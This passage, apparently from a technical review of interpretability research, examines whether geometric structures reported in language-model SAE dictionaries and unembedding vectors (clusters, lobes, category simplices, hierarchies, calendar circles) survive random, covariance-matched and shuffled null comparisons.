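Vectors can also be similar because they spread out in only a few directions. If random vectors effectively occupy D dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines is about 1/√D. With D = 20, this is 0.22, and each of our 24,576 vectors would have about 250 links at a cutoff of 0.5, even without a shared direction.

Decoder vectors are probably not squeezed this much. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of decoder vectors in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304-dimensional activations. The variance along the kth principal component fell off roughly as k^(−0.47). If the same slope held for all 2,304 dimensions, D would be about 1,200 and the cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for a perfectly round cloud. This much elongation would produce essentially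 no links at 0.5.

The groups that the threshold method finds are very likely not due to chance, at least as patterns in the dictionary. This conclusion doesn't extend to spectral clustering, which must divide the cloud of vectors somewhere and tends to base the division on any elongation in the cloud. A suitable null for spectral clustering would be noise with the same mean and covariance as the decoder vectors, rescaled to unit length and clustered in the same way.

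### What a matched covariance can reproduce

Abrahao used a null of this kind on activations and found that it accounted for most of an apparently enormous effect. For each of several hundred common tokens, or about 25,000 in the larger data sets, Abrahao averaged the activations at positions where that token came next. Abrahao then sorted these averages into categories with k-means, a clustering method that minimises the distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. To measure the quality of the categories, Abrahao divided the variance within them by the squared distance between their centres, then compared the result with the value for shuffled categories.

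On the larger vocabulary, the real categories did 703 to 865 times better than shuffled ones. But Gaussian clouds with the same covariance and no linguistic content did 458 to 769 times better than their own shuffled categories. On the smaller vocabulary, the ratios were 20 to 31 for the real data and 12 to 25 for the Gaussian clouds. Across both vocabularies, the ratios for the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times those for the Gaussian clouds. Abrahao had cited the hundreds-fold separations as evidence in earlier work, but now regards them as mainly an effect of running k-means on any elongated cloud.

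Shuffling is a very easy baseline to beat here, because shuffled categories all have nearly the same centre. If we divide 24,000 people into a taller and a shorter half, the average heights of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with typically about 0.01 if we divide them at random. By Abrahao's measure, the division by height is about 40,000 times better, even though heights follow a single bell curve with no gap in the middle. This factor grows with the number of people, which helps explain why the larger vocabulary gave so much larger ratios.

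The Gaussian null errs the other way, because it includes any spread that the categories created. If a model has learned to separate verbs from nouns, the noise will also be stretched along the direction that separates them, and k-means will split it in the same place as the decoder vectors.

Suppose every point lies at exactly one of two positions along some direction, and the other directions together hold ten times as much variance. These two categories are perfectly sharp, but by Abrahao's measure they would beat a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance by a factor of only about 1.6. The numbers would differ with ten categories, but a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 doesn't show that the categories are weak or blurred. Counting the points halfway between two centres would be more informative, because sharp categories would leave that region empty, unlike a Gaussian cloud.

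Training creates some of the spread that is built into the null. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints, differences between categories made up 0.2% of the variance before training and 20% after about a billion tokens. In the Pythia models, another open family, the share rose from about 3% to a peak of 15% to 21%. An untrained network and a covariance-matched cloud are therefore complementary controls.

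*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a similar idea to individual latents. For 512 of the most active latents in an SAE on Pythia 70M, Enkhbayar generated artificial copies that kept the correlations among the latents but had no link of their own to whether a film review was positive. Only 129 latents beat their copies by enough to pass, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The test measures what a latent adds to the other 511, so one of two near-duplicates may fail because the other carries the same information. One would expect this to happen most in clusters of similar decoder vectors. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in describing the 75% that failed as noise or spurious correlations.

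### SAEs on untrained networks

A cluster in the dictionary can be very unlikely to arise by chance even if the dictionary reflects little of what the model learned. To test how much dictionaries depend on that learning, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the original models and several randomised versions. For each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the latent, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated it.

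The scores were similar for trained and randomised networks, particularly in the larger models. They were near chance only in the control with fresh noise for each token. Trained and randomised networks differed mainly in the range of tokens that activated a latent. In randomised networks, most latents activated on only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks the range widened in later layers.

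An SAE can find an easily explained latent, such as one that responds only to "Monday", even in a network that has learned nothing. But if all the weights are random, including the embeddings, the latents for weekdays shouldn't form a cluster. "Monday" and "Tuesday" would enter the network as unrelated vectors, so the decoder vectors of their latents should be close to perpendicular. If the randomised network keeps its trained embeddings, the cluster might survive. Heap and colleagues scored latents one at a time, so their results don't test these predictions, but doing so would take little compute.

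Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two cases also differ in the proportion of decoder vectors that recur in nearly every run when SAEs are trained with different random seeds. This proportion fell sharply when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although their automatic explanations could still score highly. A random network can therefore yield latents that are easy to describe but apparently differ from run to run.

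### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In a *frozen decoder*, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them. In a *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine when each latent responds stay random. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must be at least 0.8.

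The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing means predicting a concept, such as the language of a text, from the one or five most informative latents. Causal editing means changing latents so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
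|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and causal editing. Still, the differences are surprisingly small, given that the baseline dictionaries are made largely of random directions. In an experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

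A frozen decoder whose vectors point in uniformly random directions is the random example above, so the threshold method would find no groups in it. An SAE with such a decoder still scored 0.67 on one-latent probing. (The frozen decoder in the table did slightly better because its random vectors had the same covariance as the activations.) We therefore can't infer from a good score on these benchmarks whether a dictionary has clusters, and a dictionary with thousands of groups at a cutoff of 0.5 must have moved far from a uniformly random start.

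The soft-frozen decoder is a harder case, but clusters may be more revealing than the benchmarks here too. Suppose two decoder vectors start out perpendicular and both turn as far as the constraint allows towards a third direction, perpendicular to both. Their cosine similarity will be 0.6², or 0.36, which is still below the cutoff. If they turned towards each other instead, it could reach 0.96, so the argument is not conclusive, but clustering a soft-frozen dictionary would settle the question.

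Korznikov and colleagues consider whether latents might be meaningful as groups instead of individually. They treat probing with five latents as a partial test of this, and the fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. But they choose the five latents that best predict a concept, and the decoder vectors of those latents need not be similar. The result is therefore evidence about whether a concept is spread over several latents, but much weaker evidence about whether a geometric cluster such as the weekdays is real.

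### Do clusters recur when the seed changes?

A natural check on any cluster is to train the SAE again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

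Only 30% of the latents were shared across SAEs in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in one with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent it was paired with in another SAE was almost unrelated.

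A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than random directions could produce, so the shared latents are not due to chance. Comparing seeds is also a good way to detect a soft-frozen dictionary. The same arithmetic as before shows that two runs with different starting points could reach a cosine of only about 0.36 by turning towards the same feature, so they would share almost no latents.

The share of latents that recur across training runs depends a good deal on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across seeds in an SAE with only 15 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference between types of SAE in layer 7 of GPT-2. For TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, 52% of decoder vectors recurred in at least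 95% of runs. For the older type, which penalises the total activity of the latents, the figure was 81%, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Bloom's SAE, in which Engels and colleagues found the GPT-2 circles, is of the older type, so its decoder vectors are probably more reproducible than the figure of 30% suggests.

SAEs also share more latents when they are trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the small samples were already enough for good reconstruction. These figures may overstate the agreement, because in two of the three matched pairs shown as examples, the latent has the same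 position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the two runs began from the same random values.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same seed. Because these SAEs shared starting values, finding the same cluster in neighbouring layers is weaker confirmation than it seems.

None of this measures clusters directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single latents. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives good reason to expect this for a circle. They built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. The runs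 used different vectors for much the same plane. If weekdays lie in a plane, their individual decoder vectors should be unstable too.

The evidence from real models is weaker. The recurring subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable decoder vectors in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the 768-dimensional space. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of any vector in that space. A random plane would capture only about 0.3%, so if the weekday clusters from several SAEs spanned nearly the same plane, that would be strong evidence that the plane doesn't depend on the seed.

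### Parallelograms among concepts

Li and colleagues looked for shapes other than circles in the dictionary. The best-known is the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", in which the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Li and colleagues calculated the differences between all pairs of decoder vectors for Gemma 2 2B and grouped them with k-means. If a single direction turns countries into their capitals, all the country–capital differences should fall into one cluster. In their first search, they found "mostly noise".

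This may be partly because differences between vectors can form clusters even when the vectors themselves are unrelated. For example, if "cat", "seven" and "Paris" are perpendicular unit vectors, the differences "cat" minus "Paris" and "seven" minus "Paris" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "Paris". K-means can easily group all the differences that subtract "Paris", and such a cluster contains no parallelogram.

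Li and colleagues instead suggest that properties such as word length obscure the clusters. They examined the model's own early activations, rather than decoder vectors, for word pairs with known relationships. The largest component of the differences between paired words mainly reflected word length. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", which distorts the step from country to capital. They called such components distractors and removed them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which labelled groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The clusters then became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer.

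The word-length component is a convincing discovery, but the improvement from LDA is less convincing because LDA uses the labels. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and with fewer word pairs than that, some projection will usually shrink every labelled group to a single point, even if the labels are random. To rule this out, one could shuffle the relationships among the word pairs and run LDA again, or better, fit the projection on some pairs and look for parallelograms among others. The result also concerns activations on chosen words, so it doesn't show that the original search through the dictionary succeeded.

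### Lobes

On a larger scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same texts also have similar decoder vectors. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that latents with similar decoder vectors add similar directions to the activation but may still respond to different tokens.

"The Geometry of Concepts" ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 were active in the same block of 256 tokens. Spectral clustering on these records, without using the decoder vectors, divided the latents into "lobes". With two lobes, it separated latents for code and mathematics from latents for English prose. With three, it mostly split the prose lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

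Li and colleagues then tested the link with geometry in two ways. First, they clustered the decoder vectors separately by cosine similarity and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the baseline with randomly permuted cluster labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on a held-out 20% of latents. It scored 74 standard deviations above the baseline with random unit vectors in place of the decoder vectors. They conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

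These are reasonable nulls for the claim that latents active in the same texts tend to have similar decoder vectors. A covariance-matched cloud would hardly be stricter, since random vectors unrelated to the lobes can't predict them, however elongated the cloud is. The huge numbers of standard deviations don't show that the link is strong, because with 16,000 latents the baseline barely varies between random runs, and even a modest link would be many standard deviations away.

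A stricter permutation would swap labels only between latents that are active about equally often. In a different analysis, Abrahao found a correlation of −0.61 between how often a category's words occur and how far its centre lies from the overall average. When Abrahao shuffled the categories only among words of similar frequency, the correlation was still −0.44. Frequency may likewise affect both a latent's lobe and its position. This could account for part of the agreement, though frequency seems unlikely to explain why code and prose separate.

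Beating the random baselines does not show that the lobes are distinct. Suppose latents lie along a continuum from pure code to pure prose, with most of them somewhere in the middle, and neighbours on this continuum tend to be active together. Spectral clustering, set to produce two lobes, would still split the continuum in two. The decoder vectors would predict the lobes well, and both tests would score far above the random baselines, even though the continuum has no gap. Testing for distinct lobes would require a baseline that keeps the link between geometry and activity and removes only the gaps.

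Li and colleagues also tested whether the decoder vectors are more clustered than their covariance implies. They reduced the vectors to 100 principal components, estimated the entropy of the cloud from the distances between near neighbours, and compared it with the entropy given by the formula for a Gaussian of the same covariance. The cloud had lower entropy, which indicates more clustering, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the estimate assumes that the density hardly changes between a point and its neighbours, but in 100 dimensions even near neighbours are far apart. Applying the same estimate to simulated Gaussian points, instead of using the formula, would show how much of the difference is real.

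## Category simplices that random vectors also form

High-dimensional spaces have regularities of their own that are easy to mistake for something a model has learned. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile lie at the corners of a simplex. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and so on, with one more corner for each added dimension. They also reported that the vector for a general concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for two of its subtypes.

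These shapes are formed by a model's unembedding vectors, not its activations. A model has one fixed unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y. After reading a text x, it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation. Park and colleagues worked mainly on Gemma 2B, an open Google model with about 256,000 such vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Their method covers only concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore studies the intermediate layers, where it can include names such as "Babe Ruth".

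### Whitening and the vector for a concept

The angles between unembedding vectors are partly a convention. If we multiply all of them by an invertible matrix and adjust the final activations to compensate, every probability stays the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues work with the whitened vectors

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Whitening moves the centre of the cloud of vectors to the origin, then stretches or squeezes the cloud until its variance is 1 in every direction. Park and colleagues chose it because concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, should then be perpendicular. The perpendicular pattern disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them. Whitening may also be useful for other purposes. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that the unwhitened vectors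 gave no meaningful features.

For the concepts, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Each concept w has a list of all the words below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both mammal and animal. They then calculated

u = Cov(g_w)⁺ E(g_w), rescaled to length 1, and ℓ_w = (u·E(g_w)) u,

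where E(g_w) is the average of the whitened vectors on the list and Cov(g_w)⁺ is a pseudo-inverse of their covariance. This is a variant of LDA. It starts from the average and tilts it towards directions in which the words on the list differ little. If we score a word by g(y)·ℓ_w / ‖ℓ_w‖², the average word on the list gets exactly 1. Ideally, every animal word would score 1 on the "animal" vector and every other word 0.

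The perpendicular pattern follows from this ideal. If adding the "animal" vector to an activation made "dog" more likely relative to "parrot", it would also shift the balance between mammals and birds, so the vector would not be purely about animals. The "animal" vector must therefore have the same dot product with both groups, which makes it perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. By a similar argument, it is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. The argument for simplices is that a model can set the probabilities of several categories freely only if no category's vector lies on the line or plane through the others.

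### Why a few points almost always form a simplex

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that random data gives similar results. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and these formed a simplex too. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still formed a simplex.

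The simplices are not evidence that the model learned anything. As *The Simplex Geometry of Graphs* (2018) explains, D + 1 points determine a simplex in D dimensions if they satisfy an independence condition, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions have essentially no chance of lying in one plane, so they form a tetrahedron.

Four random points in a high-dimensional space form a nearly regular tetrahedron. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) showed in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* that as the dimension grows, a fixed number of random points tend towards the corners of a regular simplex, and almost all the randomness is in how the simplex is rotated. For Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions, pairwise distances vary by about 1.6%.

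In the published plots, words gather near the corners, which looks more impressive than four bare points. But Park and colleagues plotted the full word lists, so the plots show the same words that they used to compute the vectors. Suppose we represent words by random Gaussian vectors in 2,048 dimensions, average 100 of them, and score every word against the average. Those 100 words will score about 1, because each contributed to the average, and all other words will score about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in each group. The two groups will hardly overlap, even though the 100 words share no meaning.

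LDA can make the groups tighter still. As in the search for parallelograms, it can shrink even a random group to a single point if the group has few enough words. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this effect "data piling". Park and colleagues regularise their covariance estimate, which probably prevents complete piling, but equal scores for the words used to compute a vector are still weak evidence.

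In reply, Park, the lead author, argued that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which shapes for categories follow naturally. The theory predicts that words concentrate at the corners, but Park acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. The simplex claim also became less prominent, moving from a numbered theorem on the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* to an appendix in the conference version of the paper, which mainly describes categories as polytopes. Describing them this way adds little evidence, because a polytope here is the convex hull of the category vectors, and any set of points has a convex hull.

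Words that weren't used to estimate the vectors are more informative. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the words in its list and scored the other 30%. These held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So the words in a real category share something that extends to new words, unlike the words in a random list.

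### What whitening forces

Golechha and colleagues attribute the perpendicular vectors to the whitening. A short proof shows that they are right when there are no more vectors than dimensions.

Let the n whitened vectors be the columns of a matrix Z with d rows, so that the entries of ZᵀZ are their dot products. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) explain in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening makes all the nonzero eigenvalues of ZZᵀ equal to 1, apart from a constant factor. ZᵀZ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If the original vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, then all n eigenvalues of ZᵀZ equal 1. The only symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all 1 is the identity, so any two whitened vectors have a dot product of 0, whatever their dot product was before.

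Subtracting the mean changes this slightly, because n vectors that add up to zero can't be linearly independent. They form a regular simplex around the origin, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1). This agrees with Abramson and Goldstein's theorem in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* that p + 1 points in p dimensions are all equally far apart exactly when their covariance is a multiple of the identity. So whitening a small set of points using its own covariance always produces a regular simplex.

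But Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so ZᵀZ has only d eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest are zero, which constrains the dot products much less. If all the vectors have the same length, the root mean square of the cosines must be about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, as for random vectors. This is an average over some 33 billion pairs, and individual pairs can differ widely from it. Up to 125 words could all point in exactly the same direction. The constraint only becomes tight for larger groups. For example, the average cosine among 1,000 words could not exceed about 0.12.

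Wadia and colleagues also count the numbers needed to describe all the dot products in a data set. For Gemma's vocabulary, whitening lowers this count by only about 0.4%, from 522 million to 520 million. The statement "almost everything is almost orthogonal" is therefore true of Gemma's whitened vectors, but it would be true even if the words for animals were very similar to one another.

Golechha and colleagues also plotted words for joy and sadness and concluded that opposite concepts have perpendicular vectors, although one might expect the vectors to point in opposite directions. Park replied that the plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it contained no estimate of a joy vector. When Park estimated one from the same lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors, so the two are somewhat similar rather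 than perpendicular. This fits the theory, in which joy and sadness share an "emotion" component and the contrast between them is the difference of their vectors. Subtracting the sadness vector alone may therefore not make a model happier.

### Perpendicular because the lists overlap

High dimension alone doesn't explain why a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular, and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal would point partly away from ℓ_animal. The cosine between the difference and ℓ_animal would be about −0.71 if the two concept vectors had equal length.

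Park and colleagues identified another cause: the child's words are also on the parent's list. In their example, a meaningless child concept contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept vector is the average of its list. The parent's dot product with the child is 3 × (1/6) × (1/3) = 1/6, and its dot product with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6, so the difference between child and parent is exactly perpendicular to the parent.

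Averages of real word vectors face a similar constraint. If the children's word lists don't overlap and together make up the parent's list, the parent's vector is the weighted average of the children's vectors. With the same weights, the differences between children and parent average to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. When the lists are complete, only the scatter of these dot products around zero can be informative.

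Park conceded that the first version of the paper "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a second version with more baselines. To break the overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a random 70% of its list, drawn separately for each concept. The last column of the table gives values calculated for averages of random, perpendicular vectors. The calculation uses parent and child lists of equal length in the first row and a child list half as long as the parent's in the other rows.

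| Unembedding vectors | Word lists | Reported cosine of (child − parent) with parent | Calculated for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Full, with a random concept as parent | Far from 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled | Full | Close to 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Real | Full | Close to 0 | – |
| Real | Separate 70% samples | Close to 0 | – |

The value of −0.24 comes from the same arithmetic as before. With 100 words on the parent's list and 50 on the child's, the samples contain 70 and 35 words and share 24.5 on average. The parent's dot product with the child is 24.5/(70 × 35), or 0.010, but its dot product with itself is now 1/70, or 0.014, so the two no longer cancel.

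### How much the split establishes

The split shows that overlap between the lists can't fully explain the result for the real embeddings. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha and colleagues, calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That description fits the simplices and the results from full lists, but it is too strong for the result from the split.

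However, the real vectors might pass simply because words in a real category resemble one another. The average of 70 animal words then hardly depends on which 70 we pick, so the cosine stays near zero. Suppose all the words on a parent's list have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, and the "child" is a random half of the list. With the same list sizes, the expected cosine after the split is about −0.08, much closer to zero than −0.24. A random half of the animals could therefore do nearly as well as the mammals. A test for hierarchy would keep the real parent lists and draw the children at random from them.

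The shuffle may also have been too weak a control. Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to the lists, such as "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" for "dog". If they sampled these forms separately, as their description suggests, many held-out words had a near-duplicate among the words used for the estimate. Shuffling individual tokens separates the forms of a word, so real and shuffled vectors differ for a reason unrelated to animals. If every word on a nonsense list had four identical forms, the expected cosine after the split would be about −0.09 instead of −0.24. Real forms are not identical, so the effect would be smaller, but a fairer shuffle would move all the forms of a word together. Keeping them together in the split would also make the test on held-out words more convincing.

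The similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence for a hierarchy. Mammal and bird have few or no words in common, so overlapping word lists can't make their vectors similar. In the real embeddings, concepts close together in WordNet had clearly similar vectors, but after the shuffle, sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular. This supports the idea that "mammal" and "bird" share an "animal" component, although it doesn't show that the rest of each vector is exactly perpendicular to that component.

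Park and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the contrast between animal and plant to the final activation. This raised animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 logits on average (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities). Reptile words hardly changed relative to mammal words, with a shift of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 1.2. In this layer, each change is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two word vectors, and it doesn't depend on the text. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again, and it used the full lists.

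For random vectors with two lists of 150 words, the same calculation gives a change of about 5.2 between the lists and zero between two subtypes within one of them, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Another contrast, between scientists and contestants, gave 14.4. Random lists of at least 50 words would give no more than about 9, so this seems to reflect a real difference between the categories.

Even a genuine hierarchy may not have formed for the reason Park and colleagues give, that a model needs to adjust one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built artificial vectors from a simple rule, fitted to text, for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet. They repeated the parent–child test with 70% samples, and the cosines were again near zero, though not exactly zero. Nobody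 had trained these vectors to control a model's output, so passing the test isn't evidence that the hierarchy formed for that reason. Gemma may still use the hierarchy.

### A null for the whole procedure

The shuffled embeddings led to opposite conclusions depending on which words were chosen for each list, a step that seems like mere preparation. Comparing the real vectors only with random directions, as in the noise tests for clusters, would not have revealed this, because random directions have no word lists. A null test for this procedure has to preserve how the lists are nested, their lengths and the families of word forms, and then repeat the whitening, the LDA and the split.

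*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes a similar test for the difference between two groups. The method finds a direction that separates the groups, projects the data onto it and calculates a test statistic. It then permutes the group labels and finds a new direction for each permutation, because keeping the original direction would give an unfair advantage to the real labels, which the method used to choose it. For WordNet, the equivalent is to reassign whole word families at random and re-estimate every concept vector. A second version would reassign families only within each parent's list.

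## The month circle in word co-occurrence statistics

Nava and Wyart's artificial vectors, built only from a rule for how often words appear together, passed the test for a hierarchy. The calendar circles may also come from such co-occurrence statistics. If so, the circle is already in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words at the network's input, and carries over to the later layers.

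### From counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this idea in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They began with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window of text, and P_i the frequency of word i. The normalised co-occurrence is

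M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

M is zero if the two words appear together exactly as often as their separate frequencies predict, and positive if they appear together more often. It is generally a good approximation to the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and predicted frequencies, which linguists call pointwise mutual information. For a pair that appears together twice as often as predicted, M is 0.67, while the logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

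Karkada and others had shown earlier that training word2vec roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products reproduce M. The best vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. Word i has the coordinate φ_μ(i)·√|λ_μ| along axis μ, where φ_μ is the μth eigenvector and λ_μ its eigenvalue, and a model with d dimensions keeps the d largest eigenvalues. The shape that the months form in such a model therefore follows from co-occurrence counts.

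Karkada and colleagues then also assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February should co-occur about as often as November and December, or December and January. Each row of the months' co-occurrence table is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

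### A week of invented counts

A week is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose M is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Neighbouring days then appear together about 1.9 times as often as expected from their individual frequencies, and days three apart about 1.2 times.

Now take a wave that goes up and down k times in a week, with the value cos(2πkj/7) on day j. Multiplying it by M replaces the value on each day with a weighted sum over all seven days. If c_d is the co-occurrence at distance d, the two days at that distance from day j contribute

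c_d [cos(2πk(j − d)/7) + cos(2πk(j + d)/7)] = 2c_d cos(2πkd/7) · cos(2πkj/7).

This is the original value on day j times a number that is the same for every day. The wave therefore keeps its shape, which makes it an eigenvector, with the eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)].

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, and together the two waves place the days around a circle. The wave for k = 0 is constant and has eigenvalue 3.2, but PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, which leaves three planes.

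| Waves per week (k) | Eigenvalue (twice) | Share of variance | Order of the days around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.254 | 66% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.442 | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.204 | 11% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The first two principal components show a perfect circle in calendar order. The remaining third of the variance lies in two other circles, in which the days come in a different order. By the usual formula, the seven points have an effective dimension of 4.0. The values of 4.8 and 5.0 that David and Fomin found in two large models are therefore not evidence that the weekdays have structure beyond what word counts produce.

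The symmetry explains why there are circles, but the leading circle follows calendar order only because neighbouring days appear together most often. If all pairs of different days had the same co-occurrence, the six eigenvalues would be equal and no plane would stand out. If we swap 0.6 and 0.2, so that days three apart appear together most often, the largest eigenvalues belong to k = 2, and the leading circle runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, and so on.

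Music provides a real example of a circle with a different order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument to other symmetries and applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The leading circle followed the circle of fifths from music theory (C, G, D and so on), in which neighbouring keys are seven semitones apart, rather than the order of the keyboard (C, C sharp, D). The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.40 when the researchers shuffled the chord names.

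### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues took real counts from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart and gave closer pairs more weight. They then calculated the eigenvectors of M directly instead of running word2vec. The co-occurrence of two months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The months formed a circle. When each date, such as "January 1", was treated as a single word, the 365 dates also formed a closed loop.

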